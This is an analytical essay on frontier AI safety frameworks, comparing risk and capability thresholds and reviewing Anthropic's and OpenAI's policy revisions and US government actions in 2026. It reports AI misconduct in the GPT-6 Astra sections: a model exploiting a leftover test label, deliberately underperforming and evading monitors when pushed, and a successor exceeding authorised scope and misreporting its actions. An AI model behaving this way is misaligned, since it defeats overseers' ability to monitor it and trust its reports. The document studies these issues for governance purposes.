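All of these definitions determine only when a company must take extra precautions. Release depends on a separate test, which the Frontier Model Forum, in a survey of its members' frameworks, calls an acceptable deployment threshold. The Forum's examples are much shorter than the capability definitions, and each depends on how the company interprets an adverb. OpenAI asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, Amazon whether they "appropriately mitigate" it, and Microsoft whether they "effectively reduce potential harms".

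### The case for and against risk thresholds

A risk threshold would state the acceptable level of risk as a number instead of describing it with an adverb. Other industries have used such numbers for decades. US aviation regulators accept a failure that prevents safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year, and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between such limits, operators commonly have to keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

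Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung collected these examples in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* to see whether AI could have something similar. Their main argument for a risk threshold is that it concerns harm to society directly, whereas a large training run or an alarming capability may turn out to be harmless. A company that measures cyber and biological risk in the same unit, such as expected deaths, can also hold both to the same limit. If it writes a separate capability threshold for each, it may accept ten times as much risk from one as from the other without anybody noticing.

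Advocates of published risk limits expect them to change how companies behave. A company that has published a limit will find it harder to ignore an inconvenient risk estimate, or to decide after seeing the estimate that the risk is acceptable. If a regulator sets only the limit, companies can still develop cheaper or better safeguards, whereas a rule requiring today's filters could lock in a poor design.

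The main argument against risk thresholds is that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about attackers and society's weak points. AI also has so many uses that someone must decide which harms count. A regulator might, for example, include a terrorist's use of a model but exclude the effects of job losses.

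People would then have to agree on an acceptable level of risk. Across the industries and countries that the paper covers, the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, a factor of 100,000. Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already accept some level of risk whenever they release a model, without stating it. That is hard to dispute, and it means that disagreement about the level is a reason to start debating it early.

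Their last objection, that companies would produce artificially low estimates, weakens their point about inconvenient results. When the limit is fixed in advance, a company tempted to raise it can lower the estimate instead, and outsiders can check a published limit far more easily than the long chain of assumptions behind an estimate. One of their remedies is to divide the estimate among separate assessors. For a biological attack, they would separately judge how much a model helps with the idea, acquiring materials, scaling up, formulation and release. This makes it harder for one person to steer the total, although each assessor may still be guessing.

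"Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI" concludes that companies should use risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds. A company would first choose an acceptable level of risk, then map how a model could lead to harm, and then work out the capability at which the risk would exceed that level. After that, staff would mostly test for the capability. The risk threshold would inform the release decision but not determine it, and would be given more weight as risk estimates improved.

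### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose people make *N* serious attempts a year at a certain kind of attack. Unrestricted help from a model would raise each attempt's chance of success by *u*, and the model's safeguards fail to stop a fraction *f* of the people who seek that help. If every attacker seeks it, then:

incidents added per year = *N* × *u* × *f*

If there are 200 attempts a year, the model raises each attempt's chance of success by 0.5 percentage points, and safeguards fail 1% of the time, the model adds 200 × 0.005 × 0.01 = 0.01 incidents a year, or one a century. If the limit is 0.001 incidents a year, the developer cannot release the model until it reduces *f*, the safeguards' failure rate, to 0.001 ÷ (200 × 0.005) = 0.001, or 0.1%.

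The calculation is simple, but a tenfold error in any one input reverses the decision.

| Case | Attempts a year | Rise in success (percentage points) | Safeguards fail | Incidents added a year | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate | 200 | 0.5 | 1% | 0.01 | No |
| First estimate, but attempts were overcounted | 20 | 0.5 | 1% | 0.001 | Yes, just |
| Improved safeguards | 200 | 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.001 | Yes, just |
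| Improved safeguards, but attempts were undercounted | 2,000 | 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.01 | No |
| Improved safeguards, but the model helps more than expected | 200 | 5 | 0.1% | 0.01 | No |

Errors of this size are quite possible because many attempts stay secret and nobody can run a realistic trial of a biological attack. If each of the three inputs could be ten times too high or too low, the original estimate of 0.01 could be anywhere from 0.00001 to 10. Experience after release would correct the estimate only slowly. A model that adds 0.01 incidents a year has about a 90% chance of causing none in its first decade, and one that adds 0.001 has about a 99% chance, so ten years without an incident would give the developer very little evidence about which kind of model it had released.

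The safeguard failure rate in the formula is the share of attackers who eventually get through. This is harder to measure than it looks, because developers' existing tests of refusals and filters usually count prompts instead. If a filter misses 1% of harmful prompts, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of getting at least one past it. That chance would be lower if the developer closed suspicious accounts and higher if attackers shared tricks that work.

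The calculation works only if the increase in the success rate is given in percentage points. A "50% increase" could mean a rise from 1% to 1.5% or from 20% to 30%, and the second adds twenty times as many incidents. Koessler and colleagues make the same point by noting that a 5% increase in deaths from heart attacks would be a far greater loss than a 5% increase in deaths from shark attacks.

The limit's scope also needs care, because if a developer applied the limit of 0.001 separately to ten kinds of attack, the model could add 0.01 incidents a year in total without breaking it. American rocket regulators once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic release and blast. They replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which left the total about the same.

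A developer can also use the formula to derive a capability threshold from a risk threshold. With a limit of 0.001, 200 attempts and safeguards that fail 1% of the time, the largest acceptable rise in the chance of success is 0.05 percentage points. The developer would set the capability threshold at the test score that corresponds to this rise. For an open-weight model, whose safeguards a determined attacker can remove, *f* is close to 100%, so the largest acceptable rise is only 0.0005 percentage points. The same limit on risk can therefore justify a much stricter capability threshold for an open-weight model than for a hosted one.

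Finding the right score is still the hard part, because the threshold now includes the error in estimating *u*. The developer benefits because people can examine the assumption in advance, without the time pressure of the week before a launch.

Given how unstable these results are, Koessler and colleagues have good reason to reject an automatic rule. But a company can override a limit that only informs its decision, so such a limit gives less of the protection against excuses that made limits attractive. Koessler and colleagues suggest that crossing a limit could oblige a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run further tests. This would preserve some of that protection, because the company would have to explain itself to someone even if the number turned out to be wrong.

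### Risk tiers and definitions of catastrophe

The European Union's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, comes close to requiring risk thresholds but sets none itself. Signatories must write and justify acceptance criteria, which are tests for whether a systemic risk is low enough to proceed. The criteria are normally risk tiers, which must be measurable and defined by what a model can do, and a company may add estimates of risk. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. Signatories must also allow a safety margin, and may proceed only if they find each risk and the overall risk acceptable.

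The code therefore sets the form of the threshold and leaves the content to the company. METR (2025) published a sample framework for an imaginary developer. It is based mainly on the code and combines example wording with placeholder sections.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework sets three tiers for cyberattacks. A tier 1 model offers about as much help as public resources do, or gives technical help with known methods. Tier 2 largely repeats the "High" threshold from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and tier 3 repeats the "Critical" threshold almost exactly. The tiers for biological and chemical weapons follow the same pattern. OpenAI has only an exploratory approach to harmful manipulation, because it thinks monitoring after release may address that risk better than testing beforehand.

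To meet the European requirement for risk tiers, OpenAI has mostly reused its existing capability thresholds, which still include the words "many" and "hardened". It has classed GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" in cybersecurity, which by its wording corresponds to tier 3, the highest in the published table. Under the code, there should be one tier beyond what the model has reached, so OpenAI would have to add a tier 4.

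OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds "acceptable levels". It considers both the scale and the probability of harm, adds a safety margin, and records the conditions that might invalidate its reasoning. Its account of how it accepts risk includes no maximum probability, so people outside the company don't know what limit the margin is measured from and can't easily assess it.

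The definitions of catastrophe do contain numbers. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade its developer's or user's control, or carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. An attack on a power grid in which a hacker directs the model step by step seems to fall outside this definition.

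The Frontier Governance Framework uses almost the same figures but refers to 50 "fatalities" and leaves out serious injuries. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework uses "severe harm" only for something much larger. Britain's National Risk Register, which the Frontier Model Forum cites as a comparison, falls in between. It classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or causes tens of billions of pounds of damage.

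| Source | Harm to people | Financial harm | Highest acceptable probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | None given |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 killed | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | None given |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | None given |
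| US aviation rule | A failure that prevents safe flight and landing | Not part of the limit | One in a billion per flight-hour |

The figures in the first three rows define how bad an event must be to count as a catastrophe. They are not limits on permitted harm, and they do not specify how likely a catastrophe may be before a developer must hold a model back. Under California's SB 53, a large developer must write its own thresholds for deciding when a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The law gives no numerical probability, and its closest term is "material". Two companies using the same definition of catastrophe could therefore disagree about whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of 51 deaths is material.

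## How AI companies apply their own thresholds

Anthropic and OpenAI have both built models that reached, or came close to, thresholds they had published. Each time, the company's own staff judged whether the model had reached the threshold. The published policy then largely determined what the company had to do in some cases, but left the main decision open in others. Both companies also rewrote their policies as their models improved.

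### Anthropic's if-then commitments

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which relied on if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain capability, such as being able to assist in making biological weapons, Anthropic had to put in place a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level. The policy described levels 2 and 3 in detail and left level 4 and above largely undefined, as Anthropic hoped to fill them in once it knew more about models that capable. The safeguards were a condition for training more capable models as well as for launching them, so Anthropic had committed to pausing if its safeguards fell behind.

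In its fairly frank announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) reported that level 3 was the part that worked. To meet it, staff built classifiers that check what users ask and what the model answers, and block content that could help with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic turned on the level 3 safeguards in May 2025, at what it considered a reasonable cost. Where it could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold, it applied the safeguards anyway. Deciding that a model might have passed a threshold took judgement, but the policy largely determined what Anthropic did next, because it specified safeguards that the company was able to build.

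The policy constrained Anthropic less on details. In its public log of changes, Anthropic (2026) disclosed several lapses during the first year. It finished one round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. In one domain it did not design its tests to establish the required safety buffer, a margin meant to cover a sixfold increase in scale, because its methods could not predict that far ahead with confidence. These lapses were small, but Anthropic responded to the late evaluations by extending the interval to six months, which it said would avoid rushed and lower-quality testing.

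A change in May 2025 is harder to dismiss because Anthropic narrowed its level 3 security standard in the same month that it began applying the standard to its models. The standard already excluded theft by highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and Anthropic widened the exclusion to cover sophisticated insiders generally. It called this a minor revision, and perhaps it was, since few companies can stop a skilled and trusted employee.

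### When tests cannot settle the matter

Anthropic's larger difficulty was that its models reached a "zone of ambiguity". They now pass most of the biology tests that staff can run quickly, so Anthropic can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low. But passing them does not show that the risk is high, because a model that can answer questions about a laboratory procedure may not be able to help a beginner carry it out.

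A test can give strong reassurance for years while models fail it, then provide very little information once they start to pass. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 30% chance that a new model could substantially help someone make a biological weapon. A model that could do so would pass a quick test 99% of the time, and a model that has textbook knowledge but would be little practical help would pass 80% of the time. The chance that the new model is dangerous falls to about 2% if it fails the test and rises only to about 35% if it passes.

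Slower tests can be more informative. But when Anthropic supported an extensive trial in a real laboratory, it found the results ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

The same uncertainty affected Anthropic's threshold for AI research, which concerns how much a model can automate or speed up the development of other models. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but said that ruling this out had become difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Publishing the report was sensible, because crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to make a case about much the same kind of risk.

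In GPT-6 Astra's system card, OpenAI retired two of the three tests it had used for the "Critical" level in biology. One of the retired tests asked a model to pick which of five proteins would bind to a target. Some early versions of Astra used a label left in the test software to work out that only one answer was correct. Astra itself scored 0% on this test, while its weaker predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.6%.

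OpenAI added three new tests and described setting an indicative threshold for each as "difficult". It chose preliminary thresholds after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. In a test of predicting how mutations change a protein's function, Astra's best score was 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60. In a test of predicting which animal cells certain coronaviruses could enter, its best score was 0.45 against a threshold of 0.75. These margins are comfortable if the thresholds are in the right place. OpenAI's framework describes indicative thresholds as fixed beforehand, but the system card introduced the new tests, the thresholds and Astra's results together, so outsiders have to trust that the thresholds were set first.

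Tests can also overstate what a model can do. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. In one task, however, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and instead used a different published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI suspected that such recall had inflated the score, so it built a second version of the test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended.

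When a company is unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold, assuming that it has is a good default for choosing safeguards. But Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other developers to act, and a company has a weak case for action if it can say only that it cannot rule out that its model has crossed one.

### What Anthropic changed in version 3.0

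Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026 and gave three reasons for the rewrite: ambiguous tests had weakened the public case for precautions, American politics had turned away from regulation and towards competitiveness, and Anthropic might be unable to meet the requirements for the higher levels on its own. For the last reason, it cited the research organisation RAND, which judged that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined levels 4 and 5 so they were easy to meet, but decided that this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

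In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic separated what it plans to do whatever other companies do from a more demanding list of what it thinks the whole industry should do. It dropped the commitment to pause when the required safeguards are not ready. It now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a set of goals that it grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. Every three to six months it also publishes a Risk Report, which explains what its models can do, how they might cause harm, which safeguards are in place and how much overall risk remains. In some circumstances outside experts must review the report with little or nothing redacted, though Anthropic's models did not yet require this when version 3.0 came out.

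Anthropic's reasons show why its 2023 policy might have forced it to stop, but a commitment to pause exists for exactly that situation. Under that policy, Anthropic would not train a model if nobody could build the safeguards the model needed. To justify dropping the commitment, Anthropic also has to argue that stopping alone would achieve little while its rivals carried on. This may well be true, but it depends on how far behind the rivals are and what safeguards they use, and both can change within months.

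A clause about competitors can deal with this more narrowly. From October 2024, Anthropic's policy allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protection, as long as Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to regulate. OpenAI has a similar clause, which requires it to stay more protective than the rival. Either clause binds the company until a particular event occurs, and outsiders can ask whether it has occurred. In version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, the stricter list is a recommendation from the start, so Anthropic is free to depart from it whatever its rivals do.

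Anthropic has kept revising the policy since then.

| Version | Took effect | Main change | Effect on Anthropic's freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Longer interval between evaluations | More |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes, and two levels for AI research instead of one | Less, if the thresholds are reached |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | More |
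| 3.0 | February 2026 | Separate company and industry lists, no commitment to pause, regular Risk Reports | More over what it does, less over what it discloses |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clearer threshold for AI research, and a statement that Anthropic may still pause whenever it sees fit | Little change |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Long-Term Benefit Trust may request outside review and approves the reviewers | Less |
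| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revised threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | Depends on how staff apply it |

In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified an ambiguous threshold. Version 3.0 referred to a model that would compress two years of AI progress into one, which could mean either that AI capabilities advance twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. Anthropic said it meant the first. The difference could be large, because researchers who write code twice as fast may still have to wait for the same computers.

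In Davis's terms for controlling officials' discretion, Anthropic has given up some of the limits that confined its choices and added publicity and review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board, provides a check that employees could not. A Risk Report can give outsiders much more information than a threshold alone did. But outsiders who disagree with the report can say only that Anthropic reasoned badly, while under the old policy they might have been able to say that it had broken a promise.

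### OpenAI's bar on deployment

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set something close to a rule for release. Staff would score each model as low, medium, high or critical in four areas, once without safeguards and once with them. OpenAI could release the model only if the score with safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that score was high or lower. The definitions still required judgement, but some were fairly concrete. In cybersecurity, a model scored medium if it made hackers substantially more productive at key tasks, for example by saving them more than half their time.

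In April 2025 OpenAI replaced its 2023 limit on releasing models with a test of whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported the change as a move from refusing to release anything above medium risk to considering high-risk models with suitable precautions. This slightly overstates the change, because the 2023 limit also applied to the risk left after safeguards, so a highly capable model could in principle meet it. OpenAI suggested that restricting a model to trusted users might be enough to do so.

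The biggest change was in the evidence OpenAI needed. In 2023 it planned to repeat its capability tests on the model with safeguards in place, and the score would fall if testers could no longer get dangerous help. OpenAI later called this approach "flawed" and replaced it with a separate assessment of each safeguard. The criticism was reasonable, because a capability test is weak evidence of whether the company would notice and close a suspicious account. But OpenAI now judges whether the safeguards are sufficient instead of comparing a grade with a limit it set in advance.

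Similar changes appear in other parts of the framework.

| Subject | 2023 framework | 2025 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Risk with safeguards must be medium or lower | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Further development of a Critical model | Risk with safeguards must be high or lower | Safeguards must sufficiently minimise the risk during development, and OpenAI halts until it has specified standards for them |
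| Alignment of a Critical model | "Dependable evidence" that it will not start Critical-level tasks without instructions | One or more of five kinds of claim, supported by evidence that OpenAI chooses |
| Outside checks | Independent auditors check the evaluations, at intervals set by the Safety Advisory Group | Outside testers take part if OpenAI thinks it warranted, "when available and feasible" |
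| Reporting | The Preparedness team reports monthly to leadership and the board | Staff report to the Safety Advisory Group on each covered model |

Critics noticed that the framework had become less firm. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Stein-Perlman objected that OpenAI generally did not say how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked, and concluded that the document "isn't much of a commitment". In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz complained instead that the framework covers only dangers that OpenAI has named and can measure. His complaint became more pressing in 2026, when OpenAI's most visible safety problems concerned how models behaved during training and whether they stayed within their instructions.

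Version 2 is stricter in some respects. The 2023 definition of "Critical" in cybersecurity required a model to find and exploit flaws "across all software projects", while version 2 requires this only for "many" critical systems. A model can therefore reach the top level sooner. Version 2 also covers in much more detail the risk from misaligned models used inside the company.

There is also some doubt about who does the work. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI says the team remains. Disbanding it would have conflicted with the 2023 framework, which assigned duties to the team by name, but Version 2 assigns it no duties by name.

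### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI first applied the "Critical" provisions to Astra. On 6 August 2026, it concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in the model, and it announced this the next day. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI was slowing development because its framework required it to.

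The evidence that followed was strong but open to dispute. In the expert-led trials, staff supervised Astra for safety but were not allowed to give it ideas. Astra broke into a widely used browser after 29 hours, but that copy turned out to lack some of the normal protections. Staff then told it to try the official version, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. It also took full control of an operating system within 12 hours. Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

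OpenAI used its judgement cautiously on this part of the decision. It classed Astra as Critical, which brought stronger duties and a good deal of bad publicity, even though it could have argued that a browser and an operating system are not "many" systems and that Irregular's results were evidence against that classification.

It is less clear whether OpenAI followed its published rule on what to do next. Under version 2, once a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework describes standards only for High. OpenAI paused a large amount of work but let some Astra training and evaluation continue under the new controls. OpenAI could argue that these controls were the missing standard and that it had written them in time. A stricter reader would answer that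 a company cannot meet a requirement to specify a standard by tightening its security and calling the result the standard. The clause does not settle this, because OpenAI never said whether it had to publish the standard or who had to approve it.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a two-week training pause, which OpenAI later linked to the Hugging Face breach. Much of the slowdown that summer therefore came from an accident, not from a model crossing a published threshold.

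OpenAI also adopted some precise rules for its own staff, which are much firmer than anything in its test for release. If its monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. Otherwise, they are expected to pause the activity. Kaplow argued that writing a rule in advance is most worthwhile for situations that come up often, as this one may. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it monitored.

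OpenAI announced a revision of its Preparedness Framework in the same post but was still preparing it the next day, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In April 2025, OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. It released Astra on 3 September under the version it had expected to replace by then. OpenAI had not promised to update the framework first, but the delay mattered because the update was the obvious place to define the safeguards a Critical model needs.

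OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra, reported that the model behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol but was harder to monitor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. But it was better at controlling the written reasoning that monitors read, and when testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught. OpenAI argued that the monitoring results came mostly from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall.

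The framework partly supports a more worried reading. It gives examples of good evidence for monitoring, and one is that the monitors catch most harmful behaviour even from an agent trained to be hostile. If this had been a binding test, Astra's results might have been a serious obstacle to release. But OpenAI describes the examples as illustrative, so it could give more weight to the evidence that Astra was unlikely to attempt harmful behaviour.

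Astra might also have had trouble meeting the 2023 threshold. It could develop high-value attacks on hardened software without human help, which was enough for a "high" rating under the old definition. To release it, OpenAI would have had to show that safeguards lowered its score to medium or below, which is a more specific claim than that the safeguards were sufficient. In OpenAI's tests, 8.5% of the prompts designed to trick Astra into helping with cyberattacks got past the model's own refusals. Filters and account checks would have stopped some of those, and OpenAI limited the most advanced cyber features to trusted users, so Astra might still have passed.

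### Caution that no threshold required

Less than four weeks later, OpenAI decided not to release Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, and confirmed the decision on 28 September (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the reason was that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether it stayed within the scope that users had authorised, and the other tested how it reported the actions it had taken (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). OpenAI had planned to use the model in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, the following month.

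No published threshold required this decision. Version 2 has capability thresholds for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but none for deception or for exceeding instructions. It also does not forbid releasing a model that behaves worse than the one before. It is unclear whether the 2023 requirement of "dependable evidence" about alignment would have covered the case, because it concerned models starting Critical-level tasks on their own, and a model can misreport its work without doing that.

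The broader standard in version 2 could have supported the decision. If GPT-6.1 Astra was Critical in cybersecurity, as its predecessor was, OpenAI had to be satisfied that its safeguards covered the risk of the model acting without authorisation. Poor results on staying within scope are directly relevant to that. But neither this framework nor OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework sets a score at which such results become unacceptable, and OpenAI could have relied on monitoring or tighter permissions instead. The "bar" that the model failed to meet therefore depended mainly on the judgement of OpenAI's staff.

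OpenAI seems to have recognised the gap. On the day it confirmed the decision, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A safety case, as used in the nuclear and aviation industries, is a full argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. OpenAI called such cases an aspiration and said it was still working on a framework to codify its practices.

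Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credited OpenAI for scrapping the model but argued that a private company should not be the one to decide. The comparison with Astra strengthens this argument. OpenAI released Astra, which was harder to monitor than its predecessor, but held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which did worse on scope and reporting. Both decisions may have been correct, since a model that tends to misbehave is more worrying than one that could hide misbehaviour if told to. But nobody outside OpenAI could have worked out from its published framework which kind of decline would stop a release.

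Anthropic made a similar choice on 30 November 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that it would delay the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to work on security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also stopped general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. The company had dropped its commitment to pause nine months earlier, but it used the freedom to pause that it had spelled out in version 3.1. It also kept the right to decide when the pause should end.

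### Why a company may abandon its own rule

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), by the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, gives a reason to distrust promises of this kind. In one example, a government wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not pay for flood defences. Once houses are there, however, the best choice is to protect them. People foresee this and build. The government ends up with houses in the wrong place and a bill for defences, even though each choice was sensible when it was made. Kydland and Prescott called such plans time-inconsistent, and argued that even a well-informed and well-meaning policymaker may do better by following a rule than by choosing the best action each time.

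A developer that promises to hold back dangerous models can end up in the same position. In this invented example, the promise is worth $300 million to the company if people believe it, because it attracts staff and customers and reassures regulators. A model has a 20% chance of crossing the threshold. If it does, holding it back would cost $1 billion in revenue but save $300 million in expected losses from accidents and lawsuits, for a net cost of $700 million. Breaking the promise would cost $400 million in lost reputation.

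| What happens | Expected value to the company |
|---|---|
| It has to keep the promise | 300 − 0.2 × 700 = $160 million |
| People believe the promise, and it breaks it if the threshold is crossed | 300 − 0.2 × 400 = $220 million |
| People expect it to break the promise, so the promise earns nothing | About zero |

Once a model crosses the threshold, the company loses less by breaking its promise than by keeping it. People who understand this won't believe the promise, so the company gains nothing by making it. The company would do better if a court or regulator could enforce the promise, and a penalty of more than $300 million for breaking it would be enough.

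The calculation changes if a competitor has already released a similar model. Holding back then costs the company $1.5 billion, because customers leave, and saves it only $100 million, because attackers can use the other model. The net cost is $1.4 billion, and the penalty for breaking the promise would have to exceed $1 billion. The promise is also less useful to everyone else, since keeping it prevents less harm. In Kydland and Prescott's example, there was no second government that would build on the flood plain if the first refused. Their argument for binding the policymaker applies most easily to AI companies when the same rule also binds the companies' main rivals.

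The timing of the companies' changes fits the theory quite well, since each company loosened its obligations shortly before or just as they became burdensome. OpenAI dropped its medium-risk limit in April 2025, and by June its models were approaching the High threshold in biology. Anthropic narrowed its security standard in the same month it began applying it, and it gave up its commitment to pause before the higher levels took effect for it.

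But companies also learn most about a rule when they are about to use it, so learning in good faith could lead to changes at much the same time. The direction of the changes is one way to tell the two explanations apart. A company that was only learning should sometimes find that its rules were too weak, while a company escaping its promises should nearly always loosen them. The record is mixed. OpenAI made its top cyber threshold easier to reach and Anthropic added outside review, both of which tightened their rules. But Anthropic gave up its commitment to stop, which is the most burdensome obligation, and OpenAI kept a duty to halt at Critical but left itself to decide when the duty ended.

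The theory is less able to explain GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's training delay, where companies made sacrifices that no published rule required. Their staff may care about the harm for its own sake, or the companies may fear another incident like the Hugging Face breach more than the example assumes. The sacrifices were also fairly small. Delaying a training run by six weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than withholding a finished model for a year while a rival sells a similar one, and neither company has yet faced that choice publicly.

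## Government decisions without published criteria: the United States in 2026

Outsiders could compare each of Anthropic's and OpenAI's decisions with the companies' published policies, however loosely the companies followed them. The US government's decisions were much harder to check this way. In 2026 it began to influence which models the two companies released, when, and to whom, through private requests, an executive order, export controls and an unpublished framework.

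### Mythos Preview and the Pentagon dispute

In the first reported intervention, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to widen access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities. Anthropic had announced the model in early April 2026 and given it to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. It then planned to add about 70 companies, for a total of roughly 120 organisations. The White House told Anthropic that it opposed the plan because of concerns about security and computing capacity, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, which relied on a Bloomberg report quoting an unnamed official.

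Security and limited computing capacity are very different reasons to restrict access to a model. Each new user of a dangerous model adds some risk of theft or misuse. A shortage of computing capacity is a reason to ration any model, dangerous or not, and someone then has to decide who gets it first.

As far as is known, officials expressed disagreement but issued no order. Anthropic sometimes acted on concerns about access without being forced to. A source close to the company told Axios (*They screwed us*, 2026) that Anthropic had revoked access to Mythos in a case involving a global telecom company, without any threat of export controls.

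By then the government and Anthropic were in a bitter dispute. Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist, according to the Reuters report *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Miami Herald, 2026). The Pentagon had been trying since February to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the administration fought for the designation in federal court. Meanwhile, the White House was negotiating to use Mythos Preview inside the government, according to Axios's *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026).

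A government can want a product and distrust its supplier, so the two positions are not strictly contradictory. But the dispute made later decisions about Anthropic hard to take at face value. A White House official told Axios that the Pentagon dispute was completely unrelated to what happened in June, but without published criteria, outsiders had little to check that statement against.

### Executive Order 14409

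President Trump planned to sign an order on advanced AI in May but called off the ceremony at the last minute, reportedly after several technology executives objected. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it", according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before other trusted partners received it, while some industry officials wanted 14 days. The order he signed on 2 June allows 30 days, as the lobbying firm BGR noted in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

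*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process for cyber capabilities. It also required them to set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model has reached that threshold, after consulting officials including the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser. Officials share the assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer may not learn how its own model scored.

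The order also directed officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers can ask the government whether a model in development meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose the trusted partners who will receive it early.

Those 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, and the order does not limit how long access can be restricted to those partners. If the government uses all 30 days and the limited release lasts another 60, the public waits 90 days without anyone violating the order. Cutting the first stage from 90 days to 30 may therefore seem to give developers more certainty about general release than it does.

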